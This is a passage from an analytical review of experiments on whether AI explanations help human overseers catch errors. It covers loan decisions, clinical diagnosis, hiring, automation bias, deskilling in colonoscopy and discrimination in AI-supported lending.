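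The participants in the two main experiments were online workers who spent seven to ten minutes judging food, so we can infer little about banks from the size of these effects. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, which is good evidence that the measures can diverge. People answered 46% of the questions correctly on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendations and 74% with explanations as well, which was still only about the level of the AI alone.

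### The value of an explanation in a decision

To put a number on how much an explanation improves decisions, Guo and colleagues begin by defining the decision, which means listing the available actions, the facts that are uncertain, how likely each fact is, and how good or bad each action would be in each case. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each signal goes with each fact and always chooses the best action. In the simplest case, two subtractions follow:

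Possible gain = best achievable payoff with the explanation − best achievable payoff without it

Realised gain = people's average payoff with the explanation − their average payoff without it

Suppose the officer sees only the system's recommendation and, in some cases, a warning that a credit record is out of date. Of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong. The warning appears on 40 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones, and each correct decision scores one point.

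1. Without the warning, all recommendations look equally reliable, so the officer does best to accept everything. She makes 950 correct decisions.
2. With the warning, 40 of the 60 flagged recommendations are wrong, but only 10 of the 940 others. She does best to override every flagged case and accept the rest. This corrects 40 decisions and spoils 20, for a total of 970.
3. The possible gain is 970 − 950, or 20 correct decisions per thousand.
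4. In a trial, officers override only half of the flagged cases and choose them no better than chance. They correct 20 decisions, spoil 10 and reach 960. If officers without the warning accept everything, the realised gain is 10.

The officers therefore get half of the possible gain from the warning, and the bank has reason to find out why they don't use it more. If the possible gain had been only 2, training the officers would have been a waste of time, and the bank would have needed a better warning.

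The realised gain can also exceed the possible gain, which is a sign that the comparison is flawed. Suppose officers without the warning don't know how reliable the system is and override 20 recommendations at random. On average, they correct one wrong recommendation, replace 19 correct ones with wrong decisions, and end up with 932 correct decisions. The warning seems to add 28 correct decisions, but telling the officers to accept every recommendation would have added 18 of those.

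The example restricts what the officer sees because, as Guo and colleagues prove, an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has all the inputs and the recommendation. The software calculates the explanation from that information, so an ideal decision-maker could work it out herself. Explanations can help real officers only because nobody can take in 300 inputs in ninety seconds. When people see all the inputs, Guo and colleagues therefore use the most that anyone could gain from the inputs as the upper limit, then subtract what people's own decisions already reflect.

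The result also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If overturning a correct recommendation does more than twice as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place, the officer should ignore the warning, and its value is zero. Where it is unclear how to weight the mistakes, Guo and colleagues propose calculating the value for a range of weights and reporting the lowest value. Someone still has to limit the range, because an imperfect warning has no value when one kind of mistake is considered vastly worse than the other.

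They applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Much of the gain may therefore have had nothing to do with the AI's reasons, perhaps because any highlighting makes people read more closely.

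In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. None of the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than 2 points. The explanations contained little that people's own judgements had missed. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers could have predicted this result by first testing a few people without explanations. A bank could run the same kind of test on a sample of old files before buying an explanation tool.

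### When an experiment can call a decision wrong

The officers who reached 960 instead of 970 may have reasoned well but not been told that a flagged recommendation is wrong two times out of three. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call decisions flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know what they can choose, what might be true, how they will be scored, and how likely each possibility is given what they see. Taking an umbrella because the forecast makes rain likely is not a mistake, even if the day stays dry.

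Many experiments do not meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues sampled 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021 and found that the standard applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as relying on the AI too much or too little. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. Fourteen paid all participants a flat fee, which gave them no financial reason to weigh mistakes as the researchers did.

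When participants have the information, researchers can look for the step at which they fail to benefit from it. The officers who override only half of the flagged cases may misjudge how often the system errs, or they may overlook the warning. They may also notice it but not become suspicious enough, or conclude that the recommendation is probably wrong but confirm it anyway because they are tired. Better information about error rates and a larger warning could solve some of these problems, but neither would reduce tiredness.

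An experiment that tells participants the system's error rate may be unrealistic, because real bank officers seldom know it. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment without this information can still show that people decide better with one display than with another, though it can't show that they were biased. A bank choosing between two screens mainly needs that comparison, so many of the 39 studies may still be useful to it. For the same reason, their criticism doesn't undermine the finding that people caught 63% of errors with similar plates and 48% with ingredients.

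### Aims that accuracy leaves out

Scoring decisions requires a correct answer, which disputes about fairness often lack. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. A bank may want to lend fairly but be unable to list every form of unfairness in advance. Any payoff it writes down beforehand leaves out the forms it didn't think of, which an explanation might have revealed.

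Hullman and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism, called value collapse, that giving people one clear target can narrow their behaviour in harmful ways. They reply that researchers shouldn't mistake varied responses to a vague task for evidence of people's values, since participants may only be guessing what the researchers want. This is a fair defence of clear instructions in an experiment, but it doesn't show that the target includes everything that matters.

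The accuracy of officers' decisions does not measure whether an explanation helps people contest them. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant in one letter that it counted a debt of €8,000 from a record dated last winter, and in another mentions only his "credit history". A test of the officer's decisions would rate the letters equally, because she has already decided, but only the first letter shows the applicant what to object to.

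Researchers can cover part of this with the decision measure by scoring the applicant's choice instead of the officer's. The applicant decides whether to object, and his score depends on whether the bank made an error. This doesn't work for an applicant who thinks the rule itself is unjust, because he and the bank disagree about the correct answer. It also leaves out his right to a true account of the decision. Random reasons would violate that right even if they improved accuracy, as random highlighting did for the hotel reviews.

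### What a standard test would have to fix

Experiments on explanations often contradict each other. For example, some found that counterfactual explanations increased trust, while another found that they only added mental effort. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) examined 37 studies and attributed the contradictions to poorly described tasks, missing context and too little testing with the intended users. Two banks would have to agree on the task, the users, the baseline, the error rate and the outcome to compare their results.

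As in a valid test of oversight, real users should do their real task, so loan officers should decide applications under their normal conditions. Ziadeh and Knoche would also have each bank report its officers' expertise in lending, data analysis and AI. Few studies come close to this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Twenty of them used novices, and seven used a simulated AI system.

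The baseline should include both the system alone and officers who see its recommendations without explanations. Another group should see sham explanations, such as reasons chosen at random, to test whether the content matters. The bank should use closed files for this test so that no applicant is harmed. Doshi-Velez and Kim would add explanations written by people to indicate how much a good explanation could achieve.

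Which explanation leads to more correct answers can depend on how often the AI is wrong. In the food experiment the AI was wrong 25% of the time, and the figures in the table give 74% correct answers with similar plates and 73% with ingredients. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, they would get 79% right with ingredients and 77% with similar plates, while the AI alone would get 95%. Actual results could differ, because the difference in accuracy when the AI was right could be due to chance and people might trust a better system more. Even so, a bank whose system is wrong 5% of the time shouldn't choose an explanation based on a test in which the AI was wrong 25% of the time.

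To measure the outcome, the banks should use the same weights for each kind of mistake and report corrected errors and spoiled decisions separately, so that others can recalculate the result with their own figures. They should also test understanding, including with some questions that can't be answered from the explanation. They should collect ratings because officers may ignore an explanation they dislike, but Raees and Papangelis warn that trust does not show whether people rely on the right outputs.

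## Whether explanations help people catch errors

An officer who reads "existing debt" correctly may still confirm the refusal. Premise 3 is that understanding the reasons helps her tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and there are now enough experiments on this to average their results. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which each decision was either correct or incorrect. People given AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people given AI advice without explanations by only 0.09.

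A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. Expressing differences in standard deviations lets researchers compare studies that used different tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations puts the average person with explained advice ahead of about 70% of people without help. A difference of 0.09 puts that person ahead of about 54% of people with advice alone, where 50% would mean no difference. If the standard deviation of loan officers' accuracy were 10 percentage points, that 0.09 would mean about nine more correct decisions per thousand with explanations than with advice alone.

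Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice, and even the small benefit that explanations add is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that its design or reporting distorted the result, for example because the researchers excluded participants after assigning them to groups. Explanations added 0.28 in the four studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure falls to 0.07 and could be due to chance.

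The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimated effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the types are equally good (the 95% interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21), but they give a bank no reason to prefer one. Haag suspects that the effect depends on how well an explanation suits the task. He couldn't test whether the AI's accuracy mattered, because too few studies reported it or it varied too little.

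Professionals may benefit just as little from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with an explanation of the prediction as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the explanation. The second increase was not statistically significant, and it could have come from just looking at the scans again.

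### How a gain in accuracy can hide missed errors

Average accuracy across all decisions doesn't show whether people caught the AI's errors. Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output, underreliance means rejecting a correct one, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. If an explanation reduces underreliance, accuracy can rise even while overreliance increases.

Suppose an explanation makes officers more agreeable, so that the share of recommendations they accept rises by 10 percentage points, whether the recommendations are right or wrong. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the officers accept 95 more right ones and 5 more wrong ones, a net gain of 90 correct decisions. Yet they are no better at telling which recommendations are wrong, and they miss more errors than before. In general, if agreement rises by p percentage points for right and wrong advice alike, and e is the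 system's error rate, then

change in accuracy = p × (1 − 2e)

This is positive whenever the system is right more than half the time, so Haag's 0.09 could come entirely from people accepting more advice. To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers have to report results for right and wrong advice separately, and some studies include no wrong advice at all. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a gain from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so anything that made participants more willing to agree would have raised their accuracy.

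People who accept wrong advice may also not have been misled by it, because they might have made the same mistake alone. The loan officer reads the same outdated credit file as the system, so she might have refused the man without any recommendation. To account for this, *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) had 52 people decide every case twice, first alone and then with AI advice. They diagnosed an invented disease in computer-generated creatures, and the AI was right 70% of the time. When a person's first answer differed from the AI's and the AI was right, the typical participant switched to its answer about two thirds of the time. When they differed and the AI was wrong, the typical participant kept the correct answer only 33% to 42% of the time, depending on the group. Nobody in this experiment saw an explanation, so it shows the problem that explanations are supposed to solve.

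### Whether people do better when they learn the outcome

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

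Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered much more. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

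This is a problem for the loan officer if the bank bought the system because it predicts repayment better than she does. But she can phone the applicant and ask whether he still owes the money, which the system can't do, so she may be better at finding an outdated record even if she is worse at judging risk.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Participants typically made 30 decisions in a single session, without practice or being told whether they were right. But an officer who has used a system for months may know its weaknesses. Berger and colleagues therefore went back to the 74 papers reporting these experiments and separated the experiments that gave people feedback (the correct answer after each case) from those that didn't.

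| Experiments with explanations | Compared with the better of person or AI alone | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Difference | 0.60 | 0 to 0.94 |

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so it isn't clear that people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. There is stronger evidence that they do worse when people get explanations but no feedback. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference, which suggests that people need feedback to learn how to use explanations.

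The evidence for this is thin, however. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and the figure of +0.30 comes from 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having tasks that suited people better. Berger and colleagues accounted for 12 other characteristics of the experiments, one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same, but they accept that only an experiment that varies feedback can show that it is the cause. In three studies for which they had data on individual decisions, people who had informative signals to learn from learned to follow an AI that was better than they were. That would raise their accuracy, but it does not show that they learned to catch the AI's errors.

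Berger and colleagues warn that late, noisy or missing feedback obstructs learning, and lending has this problem. If the officer approves a loan and the borrower defaults, she may find out a year later, but she never learns whether someone she refused would have repaid. She therefore discovers some of the loans she should have refused but none of those she should have approved, so experience could teach her to override fewer refusals even if many of them are wrong.

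The bank could still give her feedback on factual errors by checking a sample of each day's files against the original documents and showing her the next morning which debts no longer existed. This might well teach her to recognise outdated records, but it wouldn't teach her who will repay. To learn that, the bank would have to lend to some randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses.

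### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations on 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions, chest X-rays and laboratory results for patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

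Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. Explaining the biased model improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could be due to chance. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left more than a third of the lost accuracy unrecovered.

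The explanations contained strong hints that something was wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In the loan case, the equivalent would be a screen giving the applicant's postcode as the main reason for refusal. Clinicians seem to have either missed the hints or not known what to conclude from them. A model that looks at the wrong part of an X-ray may still give the right diagnosis, and noticing that it looked in the wrong place doesn't reveal what is wrong with the patient.

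Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, used a task closer to an office job. In five experiments, 1,403 students and human-resources employees acted as recruiters hiring a head of quality management for a car company. Each person decided which of 16 applicants were suitable by comparing their two-page résumés with a list of criteria. Eight applicants were suitable. The AI's advice was right for 12 résumés and wrong for 4.

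Three of the experiments tested explanations. In two, the explanation coloured the words in the résumé that the AI had supposedly found most relevant. In the third, a bar for each criterion showed how fully the applicant met it. The bar was green if the criterion was fully met and red otherwise. The researchers expected the bars to expose errors, because an applicant with only green bars should not receive the verdict "unsuitable". The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

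| Explanation | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice | All advice, unexplained | All advice, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured words, 60 seconds per résumé | 70.6 | 78.4 | 61.1 | 73.7 | 74.4 |
| Coloured words, no time limit | 72.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| Bars for each criterion | 72.0 | 76.9 | 63.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 |

The columns for right and wrong advice combine people who saw explanations with people who didn't. Wrong advice left people about ten points less accurate than no advice, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. When the advice was wrong, coloured words raised the odds of a correct decision by 26% with a time limit and lowered them by 25% without one. Neither result was significant, and the change of direction suggests both were mostly noise. Each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so the experiments could have missed an improvement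 of a few points.

People who received wrong advice with bars were also more confident in their decisions than people who received no advice, while those who received wrong advice without bars were less confident. A bank that relies on officers to ask a colleague when they feel unsure could lose that safeguard by showing them bars. Experience gave people little protection from wrong advice. In an experiment without explanations, human-resources employees made 68.2% of decisions correctly without advice and 55.9% when the advice was wrong.

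### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually give reasons without being asked, and these read more fluently than a coloured résumé or a bar chart. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented assistant that was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, some links to sources, and some both.

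The explanations in this experiment argue that an answer is correct, without claiming to report how the model reached it. The researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend, so the wrong answers came with arguments as fluent as those for the right ones. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What Theta provided | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
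|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what an overseer needs. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

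People with sources caught nearly twice as many errors as people with explanations (31.8% against 17.2%). But if the system were right 95% of the time and people responded to it in the same way, those with explanations would give more correct answers overall, about 75% against 71%.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions could have contributed to the difference. An outdated credit file wouldn't produce this kind of clue, because an explanation based on it can be consistent.

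Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Clicking may not explain this difference, since people who chose to click may have been more careful in the first place.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the same kind of explanation can fail on one task and succeed on another. They started with visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In a study with 27 people, accuracy was 37.0% before participants saw the AI's answer, 49.8% after, and 48.8% once they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, even though accuracy did not improve.

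The researchers then gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The AI answered six correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw only the AI's answers. Two other groups also saw explanations, written by a language model for one group and by a human expert for the other. A fourth group saw probabilities instead.

| Support | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
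|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This is the clearest case of explanations doing what premise 3 requires. People who saw the language model's explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and they were the only group to beat the AI's 60% accuracy. If the explanations had merely been persuasive, people would have corrected fewer errors.

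The study is small. Each group had 20 people, who saw 80 wrong answers in total, so the comparison is between 38 and 22 corrected errors. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for corrected errors, and one of the two is probably a mistake. Even the best group missed more than half of the errors. On the visual puzzles, people with language-model explanations corrected 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group with AI support. The differences between those groups could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

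### Checking, effort and persuasion

Researchers have proposed different accounts of why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps when it lets people check whether the answer is correct. A line drawn through a maze does this perfectly, because anyone can follow it to see whether it reaches the exit. An argument about a logic question comes close, since everything needed to test it is on the page. Highlighting words in a résumé shows which ones the AI gave weight to, but a reader still has to compare the résumé with the criteria to find out whether the applicant is suitable.

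This account fits the LSAT result and the failure of heatmaps. It also explains why Jabbour's clinicians gained so little, because seeing which parts of an image a model used doesn't let them check the diagnosis. Cecil's bars are harder to explain. They broke each verdict into separate claims that a reader could compare with the résumé, yet they didn't significantly help people reject wrong advice. In the loan case, the officer can check "a debt of €8,000" but not "a weak credit profile".

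Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues emphasize effort more. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and that an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough. This would explain why most of Kim and colleagues' participants didn't open a source that could have settled the question. A link makes an answer checkable, but the reader still has to open the page and find the relevant line.

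Other evidence suggests that people limit the effort they put into checking. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. The 283 participants included in the analysis made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. In part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those tested missed it.

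That figure probably overstates how careless people are. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI had suggested what everyone had already chosen, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about 46% less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Spending less time is sensible if the two opinions are independent, but the officer and the loan system rely on the same credit file. She sees the old debt, leans towards refusal, finds that the system agrees, and moves on. Because they share the same error, their agreement makes the recommendation look more reliable than it is, and she sees less reason to read the explanation.

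If people weigh effort against reward, higher stakes should make them check more. Johnson offered one group a larger bonus, required greater accuracy to earn it, and described the invented disease as life-threatening. This group took longer to decide with AI support but accepted more of its errors than the other group. This is only weak evidence against the effort account, because participants had no explanation that might have turned extra time into a useful check. Both groups also rated the task as equally important, so the stakes may not have felt very different.

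Explanations seem to persuade people who don't check them. Kim and colleagues' explanations increased agreement with wrong answers, and in the visual puzzles explanations raised confidence without raising accuracy. A more pessimistic account is that explanations are mostly persuasion, and that people accept explained advice because it sounds competent, but this can't account for the LSAT result, where people with explanations corrected more errors. The checkability and effort accounts differ on what would get people to check. If checkability is enough, the bank should replace vague reasons with specific facts. If effort matters as well, the bank also has to make the evidence easy to reach, because an officer with ninety seconds per file won't search another database for each debt.

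### An experiment to separate the accounts

The existing experiments can't settle this question because they vary several things at once. The LSAT questions differ from the visual puzzles in subject, difficulty and how easily people can test an argument. A better experiment would use the same files and recommendations throughout, and vary only the explanation shown and the time it takes to check it.

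A group of banks could give each officer 100 closed loan files and two and a half hours, or ninety seconds per file on average. Five of the recommendations would be wrong because the system had used an outdated credit record. All officers could open the current record, but for half of them it would appear at once and for the other half after a delay of 60 seconds. Within each half, the researchers would randomly assign officers to one of three screens:

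- the recommendation with no reason;
- the recommendation with a vague reason, such as "the applicant's credit profile indicates a raised risk";
- the recommendation with a specific reason, such as "a debt of €8,000 in a credit record from last winter".

The accounts lead to different predictions about how many wrong recommendations officers will accept when they see a reason, compared with officers who see no reason and wait equally long for the record.

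| Account | Vague reason | Specific reason, record opens at once | Specific reason, record opens after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | More | More | More |
| Checkability alone | No change | Fewer | Fewer |
| Effort of checking | No change | Fewer | Little or no change |

The researchers would also have to count how many correct recommendations officers reject, since a specific reason could just make them suspicious of every debt. To test the effort account further, the researchers could pay some officers a bonus for each correct decision. If effort stops people from checking, a large enough bonus should make them wait for the record. It should make much less difference to officers given a vague reason, because they don't know what to look for.

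If every decision were independent, the researchers would need about 170 wrong recommendations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in corrected errors from 45% to 60%. But an officer who misses one outdated record is likely to miss others, so about 300 per group is more realistic. If each officer sees five wrong recommendations, each of the six groups needs 60 officers, not counting any groups with a bonus.

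The result may well be mixed. Officers might check a specific reason when the record opens at once, but accept the same reason without checking when the record is slow to open. The average across both conditions could then show almost no effect, even though the explanation helped some officers and misled others.

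## What overseers need besides explanations

A good explanation does not guarantee premise 4, that the officer can and will intervene, or premise 5, that her interventions do more good than harm. Suppose her screen gives a true and specific reason for each refusal, she understands it, and she can open the current credit record instantly. In her sixth month she may refuse a man over a debt he has repaid because she has stopped opening the records. She may also see that he has repaid the debt and confirm the refusal anyway to meet her daily target.

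An explanation can even work against premise 4. In an online experiment with 200 people, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) found that explanations in themselves made people less likely to follow wrong advice. However, explanations also led people to hold the AI system responsible for the decision, which made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

### Why people stop looking

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the officer follows a recommendation despite contrary evidence in front of her. In an error of omission, she overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. A remedy for one can cause the other. If the bank adds a warning for old credit files and the warning misses one old file in five, an officer who used to check the date on every file may now check only the flagged files.

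Checking less is partly a sensible response to a good system. If 95% of its recommendations are right, most of an overseer's checks will find nothing, and each one takes time. But attention also fades when people are trying to maintain it. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) conclude that oversight based on detecting errors afterwards fails when systems are highly reliable, and ask instead which decisions should stay with a person by design.

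The officer has to act on every file, which is less passive than watching a dial, so Mackworth's result may overstate her problem. But a person who confirms hundreds of recommendations a day can start confirming them out of habit. The same can happen to someone who approves requests from an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps.

Rare errors are harder to spot than common ones. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did. Experience may not solve this. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, both expert baggage screeners and novices are often less accurate with AI assistance than the AI is alone.

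Signal detection theory suggests that some of these misses are not lapses at all. Take an officer whose ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones is fixed at d′ = 2, and suppose she wants to make as many correct decisions as possible. The rarer errors are, the more suspicious a file has to look before overriding it is a good bet. In the standard model, her best override rates are these:

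| Recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones she should override | Right ones she should override |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% | 6% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

When the system is wrong 1% of the time, an officer who maximises accuracy lets nine errors in ten through. If the bank wants her to catch more, it has to tell her that a wrongful refusal matters more than an unnecessary override, and accept more unnecessary overrides. Bank staff will probably also catch a smaller share of errors than participants did in the experiments on explanations, because errors were usually much more common in those experiments.

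### Skills that fade without practice

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. Designers automate routine work and leave people to take over when the automation fails, but people who no longer do the routine work lose the skill to take over. Gaube and colleagues treat such a handover as the least demanding form of effective oversight. The loan officer needs to be able to assess an application herself, both to take over when the system breaks down and to recognise a bad recommendation when it is running normally.

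The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared only examinations done without it, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

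Before doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it persisted when the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

However, patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period, so something other than the software may have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence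 in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could affect detection considerably.

The study's result is harder to interpret because, in the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients even with the software switched on, compared with 28.4% without it before. Perhaps they had lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it. But the patients in the later period may also have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case lost skill doesn't explain all of the fall.

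*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often 13 Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm across 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

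The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its baseline once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the researchers could have missed a modest lasting change.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors still used AI on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once people work without AI again. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software, since it made no difference to their results, and so had no lost skills to recover.

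*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The effect is plausible but not established. If it exists and lasts only while people use the system, it would still persist at the bank, because officers there see a recommendation on every file.

### Whether overseers correct unfair recommendations

An officer who pays attention and keeps her skills may still use her power badly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 people who work in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. Each also received a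 loan of 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender.

The researchers used the results to train AI systems that predicted how well an applicant would do. A "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality. The professionals then chose between two applicants 12 times, with one of these systems or with none, and earned more if the person they chose worked or repaid well.

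Those with the generic system had unusually good information about its bias. The researchers told them that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. They still followed its advice as readily as others followed the fair system's.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic system, which favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, they discriminated against women and Italians. Their stated preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it, so the overseers failed to remove the system's bias and added their own.

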